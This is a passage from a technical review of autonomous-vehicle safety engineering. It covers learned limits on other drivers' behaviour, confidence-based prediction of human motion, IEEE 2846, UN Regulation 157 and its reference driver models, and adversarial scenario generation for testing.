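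In close encounters, however, the learned limits made very little difference. Leung and colleagues scored recorded traffic on a Los Angeles highway. The lowest safety value was −0.38 under the full worst case and −0.37 with learned limits, and the fifth-percentile values were 0.24 and 0.23. Both methods thus classified some moments as unsafe, although the recordings contained no collisions. The whole evaluation used stored data, so no car drove with the learned limits.

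### Crashes missing from the data

Drivers who cause crashes often do things that careful drivers avoid, and a limit fitted to safe driving tends to exclude those actions. Leung and colleagues say that dangerous examples are rare and impractical to collect, but that their method can include any available from driving logs or simulation. They also assume that drivers always keep a way out, which lets the method infer a boundary that nobody in the recordings crossed. But this assumption makes the learned set partly a standard of responsible driving, which a distracted driver may not meet.

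Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, measured how often people left a learned set. Eight participants each completed 50 tasks in which they steered a simulated vehicle away from a robot vehicle on a collision course. Software learned to predict their steering and produced five nested forward reachable sets. In one configuration, the smallest set contained 75.2 percent of the participants' paths. The next three, with progressively wider steering limits, contained 77.1, 77.3 and 77.5 percent. Only the outermost set, which allowed all physically possible steering, contained every path.

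Nearly a quarter of the paths lay outside every learned set, and widening the sets moderately barely helped. The effect was probably exaggerated by the keyboard controls, which only let participants go straight or turn at the maximum rate, so every unexpected turn was extreme. Even so, adding a small margin to a learned set may protect against much less than a designer expects, which is why Shih kept the outermost set as a fallback.

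The experiment also gives some support for combining human data with reachability. A model that predicted steering from the vehicles' relative position, heading and distance was right 70 percent of the time. Adding the worst-case safety values raised its accuracy to 79 percent. Participants never saw those values, so their sense of danger apparently has something in common with the worst-case calculation.

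### Confidence in a prediction

A designer who doubts a learned model can have the software check it against each person the vehicle meets. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small quadcopter flying near a walking person. They used a standard model in which people usually choose actions that serve their goals:

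$$P(u)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(u')}}$$

Here $Q(u)$ scores how well action $u$ serves the person's assumed goal. Economists and psychologists usually read $\beta$ as a measure of rationality. A very high value means the person almost always takes the best action, and zero means all actions are equally likely. Fisac and colleagues instead read it as confidence in the model. Suppose the person walks around a coffee spill that the quadcopter's software has no record of. She is behaving sensibly, but the model predicted a straight line. The software lowers its estimate of $\beta$, the predicted positions spread out, and the quadcopter gives her more room.

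Their planner accepted any path with a collision probability below 1 percent, so it used a forecast rather than a bounded adversary set. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) used the same idea to set the bounds. Their software discards any two-second movement by the other driver that has a probability below 0.1 percent. It bounds the control set by the most extreme acceleration and steering among the remaining movements, then uses the backward reachable set for those bounds.

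They allowed $\beta$ three values: 20, 1 and 0.1. In a simplified example, a driver near a merging ego vehicle can slow down, keep going or swerve toward it, and the model scores these actions 0, −1 and −8. The formula gives:

| $\beta$ | Slows down | Keeps going | Swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 38% | 19% |

If the software starts by treating the three values as equally likely, it gives the swerve a probability of about 6 percent and keeps it in the set. Each time the driver slows down, the software shifts probability toward the higher values. After seven such observations, the probability of a swerve is about 0.05 percent, and the software drops the swerve from the set. If the driver then swerves, that single observation raises the probability of the lowest value to about 95 percent, and the software returns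 the swerve to the set.

### Cooperative and distracted drivers in simulation

Tian and colleagues also modeled how the two drivers influence each other. One driver leads and the other adapts, and the software estimates which role the human has taken. They simulated merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway, with 20 interactions for each type of driver. The table gives the average number of time steps in which a safety controller overrode the planner:

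| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full limits | Roundabout, adaptive limits | Highway, full limits | Highway, adaptive limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modeled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Behaves roughly as modeled | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, holds constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The adaptive limits removed most of the interventions with cooperative drivers, but with distracted drivers the software reverted almost completely to the worst case. No interaction in the table ended in a collision, although 20 collision-free runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent.

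Tian and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Without the confidence estimate, the ego vehicle relied fully on the model and collided with the distracted driver in 25 percent of the roundabout runs. When they kept the estimate but used a model in which people ignore the ego vehicle, there were no collisions. However, the safety controller took over for 24.7 steps even when the driver was cooperative, which is no better than the full worst case. Cooperative drivers kept departing from a forecast that left out their cooperation, so the confidence estimate fell. Trautman's planners froze in crowds for a similar reason.

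They also replayed 200 interactions between real drivers. The adaptive sets flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the full sets did, but still flagged some. Even a set computed with hindsight, using only the range of controls the driver applied over the next two seconds, flagged some. In a worst-case game, the opponent combines the extremes of that range in the most harmful way, which real drivers seldom do. Better prediction of people's controls therefore cannot remove all the excess caution from this method.

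### Starting with a set that is too small

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a planner that learns other vehicles' reachable sets while driving. It first assumes that other drivers will accelerate or brake by no more than 0.2 m/s² and accelerate sideways by no more than 0.1 m/s², limits that are deliberately too low. Whenever a driver exceeds the current limits, the software enlarges the control set (the accelerations it considers possible) to the smallest ellipse that contains both the old set and the new observation, and it never shrinks the set afterward.

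Over the planner's four-second horizon, the initial limits allow another car to deviate from its expected position by at most 1.6 m forward or backward and 0.8 m to the side. Limits of 3 m/s² would allow a deviation of up to 24 m in every direction.

The ego vehicle prepares two plans that share their first 0.4 seconds. It bases the main plan on the assumption that other cars will hold their velocity, and it makes a contingency plan that avoids their entire reachable sets. The ego vehicle can drive efficiently as long as it can switch to the contingency plan.

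The main test used a recorded highway cut-in in which a car paused halfway through a lane change and then abruptly continued. The test varied the ego vehicle's initial distance from that car in 11 steps, with three runs each:

| Planner | Collisions | Average speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sets, two plans | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 3.13 m/s³ |
| Fixed limits of 3 m/s², two plans | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 7.08 m/s³ |
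| No reachable sets | 27.27% | 19.86 m/s | 3.21 m/s³ |
| Learned sets, one plan | 0% | 14.28 m/s | 10.23 m/s³ |

The large fixed set made the ego vehicle drive more slowly and swerve more abruptly. But the vehicle drove even more slowly when the planner used learned sets and only one plan, so a smaller set alone was not enough to keep speed up. That planner also used a different optimization method, which may explain part of the difference. All 33 runs were variations on one cut-in, and no collisions in 33 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 9 percent.

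At a simulated intersection, an oncoming car suddenly turned across the ego vehicle's path. The learning planner kept at least 0.55 m clear of other vehicles and traveled farther than the other planners. On 1:10-scale cars, it overtook both a steady car and an erratic one that cut in. The planner's set grew much faster for the erratic car.

Sensor errors can also enlarge the set, and the planner cannot undo this. The average speed fell to 15.9 m/s when the simulated noise had ten times its normal variance, and to 14.6 m/s when the noise included occasional very large errors. Neither condition caused a collision.

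### When the set widens too late

A smaller adversary set lets the ego vehicle enter positions that the full worst case would rule out. If the other driver then does something outside the smaller set, the software can widen the set within a fraction of a second, but the ego vehicle may already be in a position with no guaranteed escape. The same delay limited the Munich software, which restored a forbidden movement only after a driver had made it.

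*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* proves that its planner is safe in ordinary driving only on the assumption that no driver exceeds the learned set within the planning horizon. The proof therefore doesn't cover the four seconds before a driver first exceeds that set, when protection matters most. A designer can restore the worst-case guarantee by starting with the full physical limits, but then there is nothing left to learn and the ego vehicle drives as cautiously as before.

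Leung and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee also fails if a driver breaks the learned limit. They suggest adding a separate detector for situations unlike the training data. This would help with unfamiliar road layouts or traffic, because the car could drive more cautiously as soon as it encountered them. It would help less with an ordinary-looking driver who suddenly swerves, since nothing is unusual until the swerve begins.

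A planner that shrinks its set after good behavior can also rule out actions the driver may still take. In the example with seven observations, the software dropped the swerve because the driver had kept slowing down, but a driver who has been considerate for several seconds can still glance at a phone and swerve. Fisac and colleagues partly address this by letting the estimate of $\beta$ drift back toward its starting point, so that old observations count for less. The planner whose set only grows avoids this error because it never removes an action, but it starts by assuming that every driver will behave well. A fixed minimum set that includes a sudden swerve might be a better safeguard, because the swerve would stay in the set however well the driver behaved.

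Designers must also decide how far the set should widen. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), they choose the lowest value of $\beta$ based on how wide a range of human actions they want to guard against, so they must still decide what other people might do, even when they learn from data. Later work on the method includes *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), which focuses on faster computation.

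### When the other party responds

Drivers may behave differently around automated cars than in the recordings, for example by cutting in more often or leaving less room if they expect the car to brake for them. Tian and colleagues fitted their model's weights to recordings of human drivers, so its predictions could be wrong for such drivers at first. Its confidence estimate should then fall and the set should widen, though with the usual delay. Another remedy is to collect data from people interacting with robots. Shih did so, but told participants that the robot would not avoid them, and people might steer differently near one that yields.

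A model can also match recordings well and work no better once both parties respond to each other. Morales and Ferreri tested this in their study of powered wheelchairs traveling side by side. They fitted a planner to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people. Each simulated wheelchair considered several paths for itself and its partner, scored every combination, and chose one according to a rule. They compared four rules:

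- The social rule chose the combination with the best total score for both wheelchairs.
- The optimistic rule assumed that the partner would do whatever suited the wheelchair best.
- The anticipating rule predicted the partner's choice and fitted the wheelchair's own path around it.
- The maximin rule assumed that the partner would do the worst thing available, and chose the path with the best outcome in that case.

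On the recordings, the optimistic rule came closest to predicting where drivers would be three seconds later, with an average error of 1.60 m against 1.65 m for the social rule. Morales and Ferreri then let both wheelchairs follow the same rule on four obstacle courses, in both directions, with three repeats. Each run lasted 170 seconds, about one lap. They compared every run with a run under the social rule on the same course. The table gives the average differences and their standard errors:

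| Rule | Change in stalls per run | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −0.04 ± 0.09 | −0.001 ± 0.027 |
| Anticipating | +0.21 ± 0.12 | −0.028 ± 0.024 |
| Maximin | +0.08 ± 0.16 | −0.054 ± 0.034 |

The small advantage of the optimistic rule disappeared. Maximin lost the most progress. The rise in stalls mentioned earlier occurred only in the anticlockwise direction. Over both directions, the rise was half its standard error, so the evidence that maximin causes stalls is weak.

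The evidence against the anticipating rule is somewhat stronger. Clockwise stalls rose from zero to 0.42 per run, and the progress score fell from 0.87 to 0.81. Each wheelchair predicted that its partner would take a contested gap, so both held back, even though neither had assumed that the other would do anything dangerous.

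## How IEEE 2846 and UN Regulation 157 set the limits

Mobileye and NVIDIA chose their own assumptions about other drivers, the Munich group took its limits from traffic law, and other researchers fitted theirs to recordings. Two public documents address this choice for a whole industry. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard, lists the limits a designer must assume. UN Regulation 157 governs the approval of cars that drive themselves on highways and specifies which cut-ins such a car must handle without a collision, partly by comparing the car with a model of a careful human driver.

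### The limits that IEEE 2846 requires

IEEE published the standard, 2846-2022, in April 2022. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the working group for more than two years. According to IEEE (2022), Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo then became acting chair, with Kevin Gay of the ride-hailing company Uber as secretary. In its May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) lists eight voting members, all of them companies: the self-driving developers Aurora, Waymo and Zoox; Uber; the suppliers Denso, Nvidia and Qualcomm; and Foretellix, which makes testing software. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. Much of the standard's content therefore comes from companies that will have to apply it.

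The standard describes common driving situations. For each one, it identifies the ways in which another road user's motion could bring that person closer to the ego vehicle, and the designer must assume a limit for each. The late draft that IEEE presented in January 2022 covered seven situations:

| Situation | Examples of limits the designer must assume for others |
|---|---|
| Following another road user | Hardest braking |
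| Driving beside one | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving between a leader and a follower | The follower's highest acceleration, gentlest braking and longest response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| Meeting oncoming traffic while passing | Highest acceleration, gentlest braking, widest wandering within the lane |
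| A junction in full view | Hardest and gentlest braking, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| A junction with a blocked view | Hardest braking, fastest change of direction, highest forward and sideways acceleration |

Most of these limits cap what other road users might do to the ego vehicle. The minimum braking rate instead assumes some help from them, because the ego vehicle's safety depends on the driver behind braking at least that hard.

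The draft expresses each limit as an inequality, such as $\beta^{\text{lon}}(t)\le\beta^{\text{lon}}_{\max}$ for another vehicle's braking, and lets the designer choose the maximum value. One company could assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and another could assume 10 m/s², and both would have made the required assumption. The draft also describes seven ways to check that a driving model uses its assumptions, from formal methods to tests on public roads, but it sets no threshold for passing.

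Unlike the Munich group's predictions, the list includes illegal behavior, such as a pedestrian crossing against the signal or a driver taking someone else's right of way. This behavior belongs in the adversary set if it has a "credible or measurable" rate of occurrence, but IEEE's definition sets no threshold for that rate.

IEEE 2846 gives regulators and customers a list of numbers to ask for, but it doesn't set those numbers, so it can't determine how much risk is acceptable. It also doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE states on its working-group page that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The working group was therefore generous in its 2022 presentation when it described IEEE 2846 as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk.

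IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice that IEEE (2025) published in April 2025, helps designers choose those numbers. It covers how to find reasonably foreseeable values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops, and check them against the driving model's output. The company still chooses the performance target. Amendment 2846a-2025 adds situations and types of road user. In May 2026 the working group was selling the approved draft and planned to issue the formal version that summer.

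### Reading a limit from traffic recordings

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The speed limit there is 50 km/h, and the recordings include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A script treated each car as the ego vehicle, searched for four situations adapted from the standard, and measured how the other road users moved. The largest value for each type of road user became the limit for that type.

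Three hours of recorded campus traffic included 328 cases of one vehicle following another, but no emergency stop by the vehicle ahead. The hardest braking by a vehicle ahead was 2.01 m/s². At that rate, a car traveling at 50 km/h needs 48 m to stop. In an emergency stop at 8 m/s², it needs 12 m, so an ego vehicle that relied on the recorded limit could misjudge the other car's stopping point by 36 m.

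The method gives a far too cautious limit for the minimum braking of a following vehicle. The lowest deceleration recorded was 0.0001 m/s², at which a car would need almost 1,000 km to stop from 50 km/h. The recorded drivers presumably had no reason to brake harder. An ego vehicle that assumed such weak braking from the car behind could never slow down in front of it. A useful minimum has to come from moments when the driver behind needed to brake.

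The largest recorded value is a more cautious limit when it comes from more cases. If the cases are independent, the largest of $n$ values lies on average at the fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the distribution. That is the 99.7th percentile for the 328 vehicles ahead and the 99.9th for the 1,464 pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Only three pedestrians walked along the road in front of a car, so the limit for them lies on average at the 75th percentile, and Certad and colleagues warn that it may not be representative.

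A designer can also choose the percentile directly. The literature review that accompanies IEEE 2846 includes a laboratory study in which people walked at an average of 1.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. When they jogged, their peak speed averaged 2.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. If the speeds follow a normal distribution, the limits are:

| Pedestrians | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
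|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1.83 m/s | 1.97 m/s | 2.12 m/s |
| Jogging | 2.99 m/s | 3.20 m/s | 3.43 m/s |

The choice of which people to measure affects the limit much more here than the choice of percentile. Going from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile of walkers raises the limit by only 0.3 m/s, while switching from walkers to joggers raises it by more than 1 m/s. The fastest pedestrian crossing the road in Aachen reached 8.24 m/s, and the literature review lists a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running jaywalkers, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A pedestrian 3 m from the car's path would reach it in 1.4 seconds at 2.12 m/s and in a quarter of a second at 12.4 m/s.

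A large fleet will regularly encounter road users who exceed a limit, even one set at a high percentile. Even one car that passes 200 pedestrians a day would encounter someone who exceeds a 99.9th-percentile limit about every five days, although most of those encounters would be harmless.

### The numbers in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists where a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and permits lane changes (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023).

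Under UN Regulation 157, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable." It must also avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, a requirement that matches the fifth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety almost word for word. Unlike IEEE 2846, the regulation also specifies numerical values.

When the system is following another vehicle, the adversary set includes the hardest braking the vehicle ahead is capable of. The system must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead unless that vehicle has just cut in and left too small a gap. At 60 km/h, the minimum gap for a car is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m. Germany's rules for automated vehicles, which IEEE cites as a precedent, allow a designer to assume that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s².

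For lane changes, the system must assume that a car just beyond the range of its rear sensors is traveling 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. The lane change must not force that driver to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the ego vehicle begins to cross the line, and must leave a one-second gap. If the ego vehicle changes lanes at 100 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h, its sensors need to reach about 81 m to the rear. On a stretch of autobahn without a speed limit, a car traveling at 200 km/h would exceed the assumed maximum. From 81 m behind, its driver would have to brake at about 5.5 m/s² just to avoid a collision.

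Another car can cut in too late for any braking to prevent a collision, so no regulator could require an automated driving system to avoid every cut-in collision. UN Regulation 157 therefore separates preventable cut-ins from unpreventable ones. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) proposed a method for calculating which collisions are both foreseeable and preventable, so that the requirements would have an explicit basis.

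### A cut-in with a speed difference of 10 m/s

Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car in the next lane at 20 m/s. The slower car moves sideways into the ego vehicle's lane at a steady 1 m/s. Both cars are 1.9 m wide and start in the middle of lanes 3.5 m wide.

The regulation measures the time to collision when the outside of the slower car's front tire is 0.3 m past the lane line. The system must avoid a collision if, at that reference point,

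$$\text{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed difference. The formula corresponds to a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². In this case the limit is $10/12+0.35=1.18$ seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The ego vehicle closes 3.5 m of that during the delay and 8.3 m while braking, and the speeds match just before contact.

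The requirement applies only if the other car keeps its forward speed, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. The car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the reference point. A car starting from the middle of its lane fails this condition if it moves sideways faster than about 1.5 m/s, because its tire travels the 1.1 m to the reference point in less than 0.72 seconds. The system therefore does not have to avoid a collision in the most abrupt cut-ins, but it must still try to reduce the risk.

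An annex to the regulation contains two driver models for deciding whether a cut-in is preventable. The older one, which originated in a Japanese proposal, represents a competent and careful human who can brake but not steer. This careful-driver model works as follows:

1. The driver notices the cut-in once the other car's center is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, since cars normally wander by up to that much.
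2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

In the example, the driver starts braking about 0.43 seconds after the reference point. The gap shrinks by 4.3 m in that time and by another 9.5 m before the speeds match, so the driver needs a gap of 13.7 m at the reference point. The careful driver would therefore crash at gaps between 11.8 and 13.7 m, where the regulation's formula already requires the automated system to avoid a collision. Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020), in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*, also found in simulation that the Japanese driver prevented slightly fewer crashes than the formula, though they considered the two nearly equivalent.

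### Graded braking in the Fuzzy Safety Model

The annex's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. It represents a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. The model first checks whether the other car, at its current sideways speed, would reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle had completely passed.

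If so, the model calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises as the gap becomes too short to stop comfortably if the other car brakes at up to 7 m/s². The critical score rises when a collision is close even if the other car keeps its speed. The model takes 4 m/s² as comfortable braking and 6 m/s² as the maximum. With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, the scores call for this braking:

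| Gap | Braking |
|---|---|
| More than 110 m | None |
| 110 to 71 m | Rises from 0 to 4 m/s² |
| 71 to 20 m | 4 m/s² |
| 20 to 16 m | Rises from 4 to 6 m/s² |
| Less than 16 m | 6 m/s² |

If the slower car pulls in 60 m ahead, the careful-driver model does not brake until the gap is 20 m, when the time to collision drops below 2 seconds. It then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². The Fuzzy Safety Model starts braking after its reaction time of 0.75 seconds, brakes at no more than 4 m/s², and eases off as the speeds converge, so the cars are still more than 30 m apart when the danger is over.

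If a rule only allows hard braking, it has to trigger late, because otherwise the car would brake hard in many harmless situations. By then, only hard braking is enough. Under a graded rule, the car can brake slightly when the danger is small, which leaves it less speed to lose later.

The Fuzzy Safety Model can also handle closer cut-ins. In the earlier example, it starts braking 0.35 seconds before the reference point because it reacts to sideways movement before the car leaves its normal zone. It needs a gap of about 7 m, roughly half what the careful driver needs.

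### The Joint Research Centre's comparison

The Joint Research Centre tested the models before the UN adopted the second model. In the 2020 version of the work, Ciuffo and colleagues simulated an ego vehicle travelling at 60 km/h and a car cutting in from the next lane at a speed 10, 30 or 50 km/h lower. They varied the distance between the cars and the sideways speed of the cut-in, and tested the regulation's formula, the Japanese driver model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety on the same cases. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prevented considerably more crashes than the other two.

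In some cut-ins, however, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety crashed where the Japanese driver did not. It braked, which kept the ego vehicle in the other car's way, while the Japanese driver never braked and got past the other car before that car had moved over. Ciuffo and colleagues called the driver's failure to brake unrealistic, but the result shows that braking can cause a collision when the ego vehicle is almost past the other car.

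*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas et al., 2022) added the Fuzzy Safety Model and checked all four models against real highway traffic. The other three either do nothing or brake fully. In the comparison, anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable cases, and the Fuzzy Safety Model best separated preventable cases from unpreventable ones. On that basis, the Joint Research Centre proposed its own model for the regulation.

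Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025), in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, later ran the same four models in the Joint Research Centre's simulator. They added a model of their own, which estimates the probability of a lane change from the other car's position and sideways speed. The table gives the share of simulated cut-ins that ended in a crash:

| Model | Ego vehicle at 10–60 km/h | Ego vehicle at 70–130 km/h |
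|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Regulation's formula | 14.1% | 20.4% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| Talluri and colleagues' model | 6.8% | 9.2% |

The simulator covers cases such as a car at 10 km/h pulling in front of one at 110 km/h, so the ranking of the models is more informative than their crash rates, which don't estimate those on real roads. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety crashed slightly less often than the Fuzzy Safety Model although its braking is all or nothing, so graded braking can't be the main reason for the low crash rates. A more likely reason is that the three best models all respond early to sideways movement. The main benefit of graded braking is that it spares passengers and following drivers from hard stops. The careful driver model brakes at 7.6 m/s² whenever it brakes, while the Fuzzy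 Safety Model never exceeds 6 m/s² and often uses much less.

The Joint Research Centre has since used its model to plan and analyze cut-in tests beyond those in the regulation (Vass, Mattas and colleagues, 2026).

### The reference drivers in real near-crashes

A model of a careful driver should at least avoid the crashes that ordinary drivers avoid. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested whether models do this, using 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked just in time. They reconstructed both cars' movements from video, removed the driver's braking, and let each model take over. With no braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

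The careful-driver model crashed in three of those 24. It braked in 34 of the 38 cases, and in 27 of them later than the real driver. The median delay was half a second. Two-thirds of the real drivers were under 35, so they were not an elite group, although Olleja and colleagues excluded cases in which distraction had contributed.

They trace the late braking to the fixed reaction time and to the reliance on the other car's position. All three crashes involved a car moving sideways quickly. If the car in the worked example moved sideways at 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s, it would reach the reference point sooner, but the driver would react no faster. The gap needed there would grow from 13.7 m to 17.3 m. Human drivers usually react sooner to a swerve than to a slow drift.

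The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 cases, and more than 2 seconds earlier in five. In one case it braked for a car two lanes away. Its sideways check predicts a conflict whenever the other car would reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle gets completely past, even if both times are long. Suppose a car 80 m ahead drifts at 0.2 m/s within its own lane. It would need 8 seconds to reach the ego vehicle's path, and the ego vehicle would need about 9 seconds to get past, so the model would brake at 3.1 m/s². If the same car were 60 m ahead, the ego vehicle would get past in about 7 seconds, and the model would not brake.

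Olleja and colleagues conclude that the careful-driver model isn't careful enough and that the Fuzzy Safety Model is probably too careful. A lenient benchmark could lead regulators to approve a car that crashes where people would not. A benchmark that brakes at the first small drift may classify a crash after a later swerve as preventable, even though no human would have slowed down in time. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the time until the other car crosses into the ego vehicle's path, and testing benchmarks on both near-crashes and crashes.

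### Waymo's reference driver and the British test

Waymo's reference driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), has a reaction time that depends on urgency. The modeled driver starts to respond when another road user's movements contradict what the driver expected, so the response is faster to a sudden swerve than to an ambiguous drift. The driver can steer as well as brake. No real person is always this attentive, so NIEON is a stricter standard than average human driving, which includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

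In 2022 Waymo simulated this driver in reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona, as the road user responding to someone else's mistake. The reference driver avoided 62.5 percent of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. Waymo built both the benchmark and the software that beat it, and the sample was small. The benchmark is still useful because it treats some crashes as unavoidable even for a perfectly attentive person, and the comparison shows that software can avoid some of them.

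British law uses a similar phrase but gives no formula for it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with these vehicles than without them. Courts already know the expression from dangerous driving cases, where they compare a driver's conduct with that of a competent and careful driver. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026 and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

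The UN has drafted a regulation for automated driving systems that covers more than highway lane keeping. Its working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and submitted it for a vote that June. The draft keeps the competent and careful human driver as a benchmark, so the weaknesses of today's driver models could matter on many more kinds of road.

### Crashes that a machine could prevent

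A human benchmark can be too lenient for an automated car, because software doesn't need 1.15 seconds to notice a cut-in and start braking. If an automated car in the worked example starts braking 0.2 seconds after the other car leaves its normal zone, and brakes as hard as the careful driver, it needs a gap of only 4.5 m at the reference point to avoid a crash. At any gap between 4.5 m and 13.7 m, the careful-driver model would classify the crash as unpreventable, although this car could have avoided it.

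A benchmark can also start from what is physically achievable. In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Solin aimed to calculate the share of cut-in crashes that braking alone could in theory prevent, and to compare two reference driver models and an automated driving function with that limit. No real car will reach such a limit, because sensors and software take time to recognize a cut-in. Steering can prevent some crashes that braking cannot. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) added evasive lane changes to one of the regulation's models and found that this made the model a more demanding benchmark, especially when the speed difference was large.

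The regulation partly addresses the objection. Its annex acknowledges that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that a human could not, and its general rule requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can. A manufacturer therefore can't excuse an avoidable crash by showing that the benchmark human driver would also have crashed. But a general duty is harder to test than a formula, and an approval authority that takes its test cases from the driver models will examine few cut-ins where a human couldn't avoid a crash.

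Ciuffo and colleagues proposed counting a crash as unpreventable only if a validated human model and a technology-based model such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety both fail to avoid it. The car would have to do at least as well as the better model in every case. They expected the technology-based model to replace the human one once automated cars were on the market. That model's parameters could become stricter as brakes and sensors improve, while human reaction times will stay much the same.

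Some manufacturers preferred to compare total crash rates. They proposed treating a car as safe enough if it crashed less often than a simulated human driver over a large set of situations, even if it did worse in some of them. This fits the public's interest in fewer crashes overall, but Ciuffo and colleagues objected that nobody had shown the simulated driver and the chosen situations to be representative. The proposal would also let a car fail in cut-ins that any attentive person could handle, as long as it did well enough in other situations.

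The worked example suggests that manufacturers could meet a stricter benchmark without making cars brake at every drift, which the Fuzzy Safety Model tends to do. The car with the 0.2-second delay waits until the other vehicle has left its normal zone, so it ignores ordinary wandering, yet it handles closer cut-ins than the Fuzzy Safety Model does. Faster reactions reduce the need for early braking, but the car then brakes at 7.6 m/s², which is dangerous if a driver with human reaction times is following closely.

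## Simulated adversaries limited to avoidable collisions

UN Regulation 157 does not require a car to avoid cut-in collisions that a careful driver could not have prevented. Engineers need a similar limit for adversarial scenario generation, in which a program steers simulated vehicles to make the ego vehicle fail. Developers use such programs because dangerous moments are rare in ordinary driving. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as a search for traffic situations that maximize a measure of risk, such as the collision rate. The adversary set here determines which tests and training the car gets, rather than which plans it can accept, as in the earlier cases.

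A simulated adversary rewarded only for collisions soon learns to cause ones that nobody could avoid. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie et al., 2026) shows a simulated vehicle driving straight into the ego vehicle's side from the next lane. Such a crash can't be used to judge how well the ego vehicle drives, because a perfect driver would have crashed too.

Unavoidable crashes are useless for training a driving policy, the software that chooses the car's actions. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by comparing the results of different actions. Suppose a crash scores −100. If braking, swerving and carrying on all end in a crash, they all score −100, and the results give no basis for choosing among them. If braking would have prevented the crash, the policy can learn to brake. Mei and colleagues add that unavoidable crashes make a policy overly cautious. This is plausible, since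 the only protection against such a crash is to stay away from other cars, but it needs evidence.

### FREA and the largest feasible region

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, limited the adversary to situations from which the ego vehicle could still escape. They call the set of these situations the largest feasible region and define it with the value

$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\;h(s_t).$$

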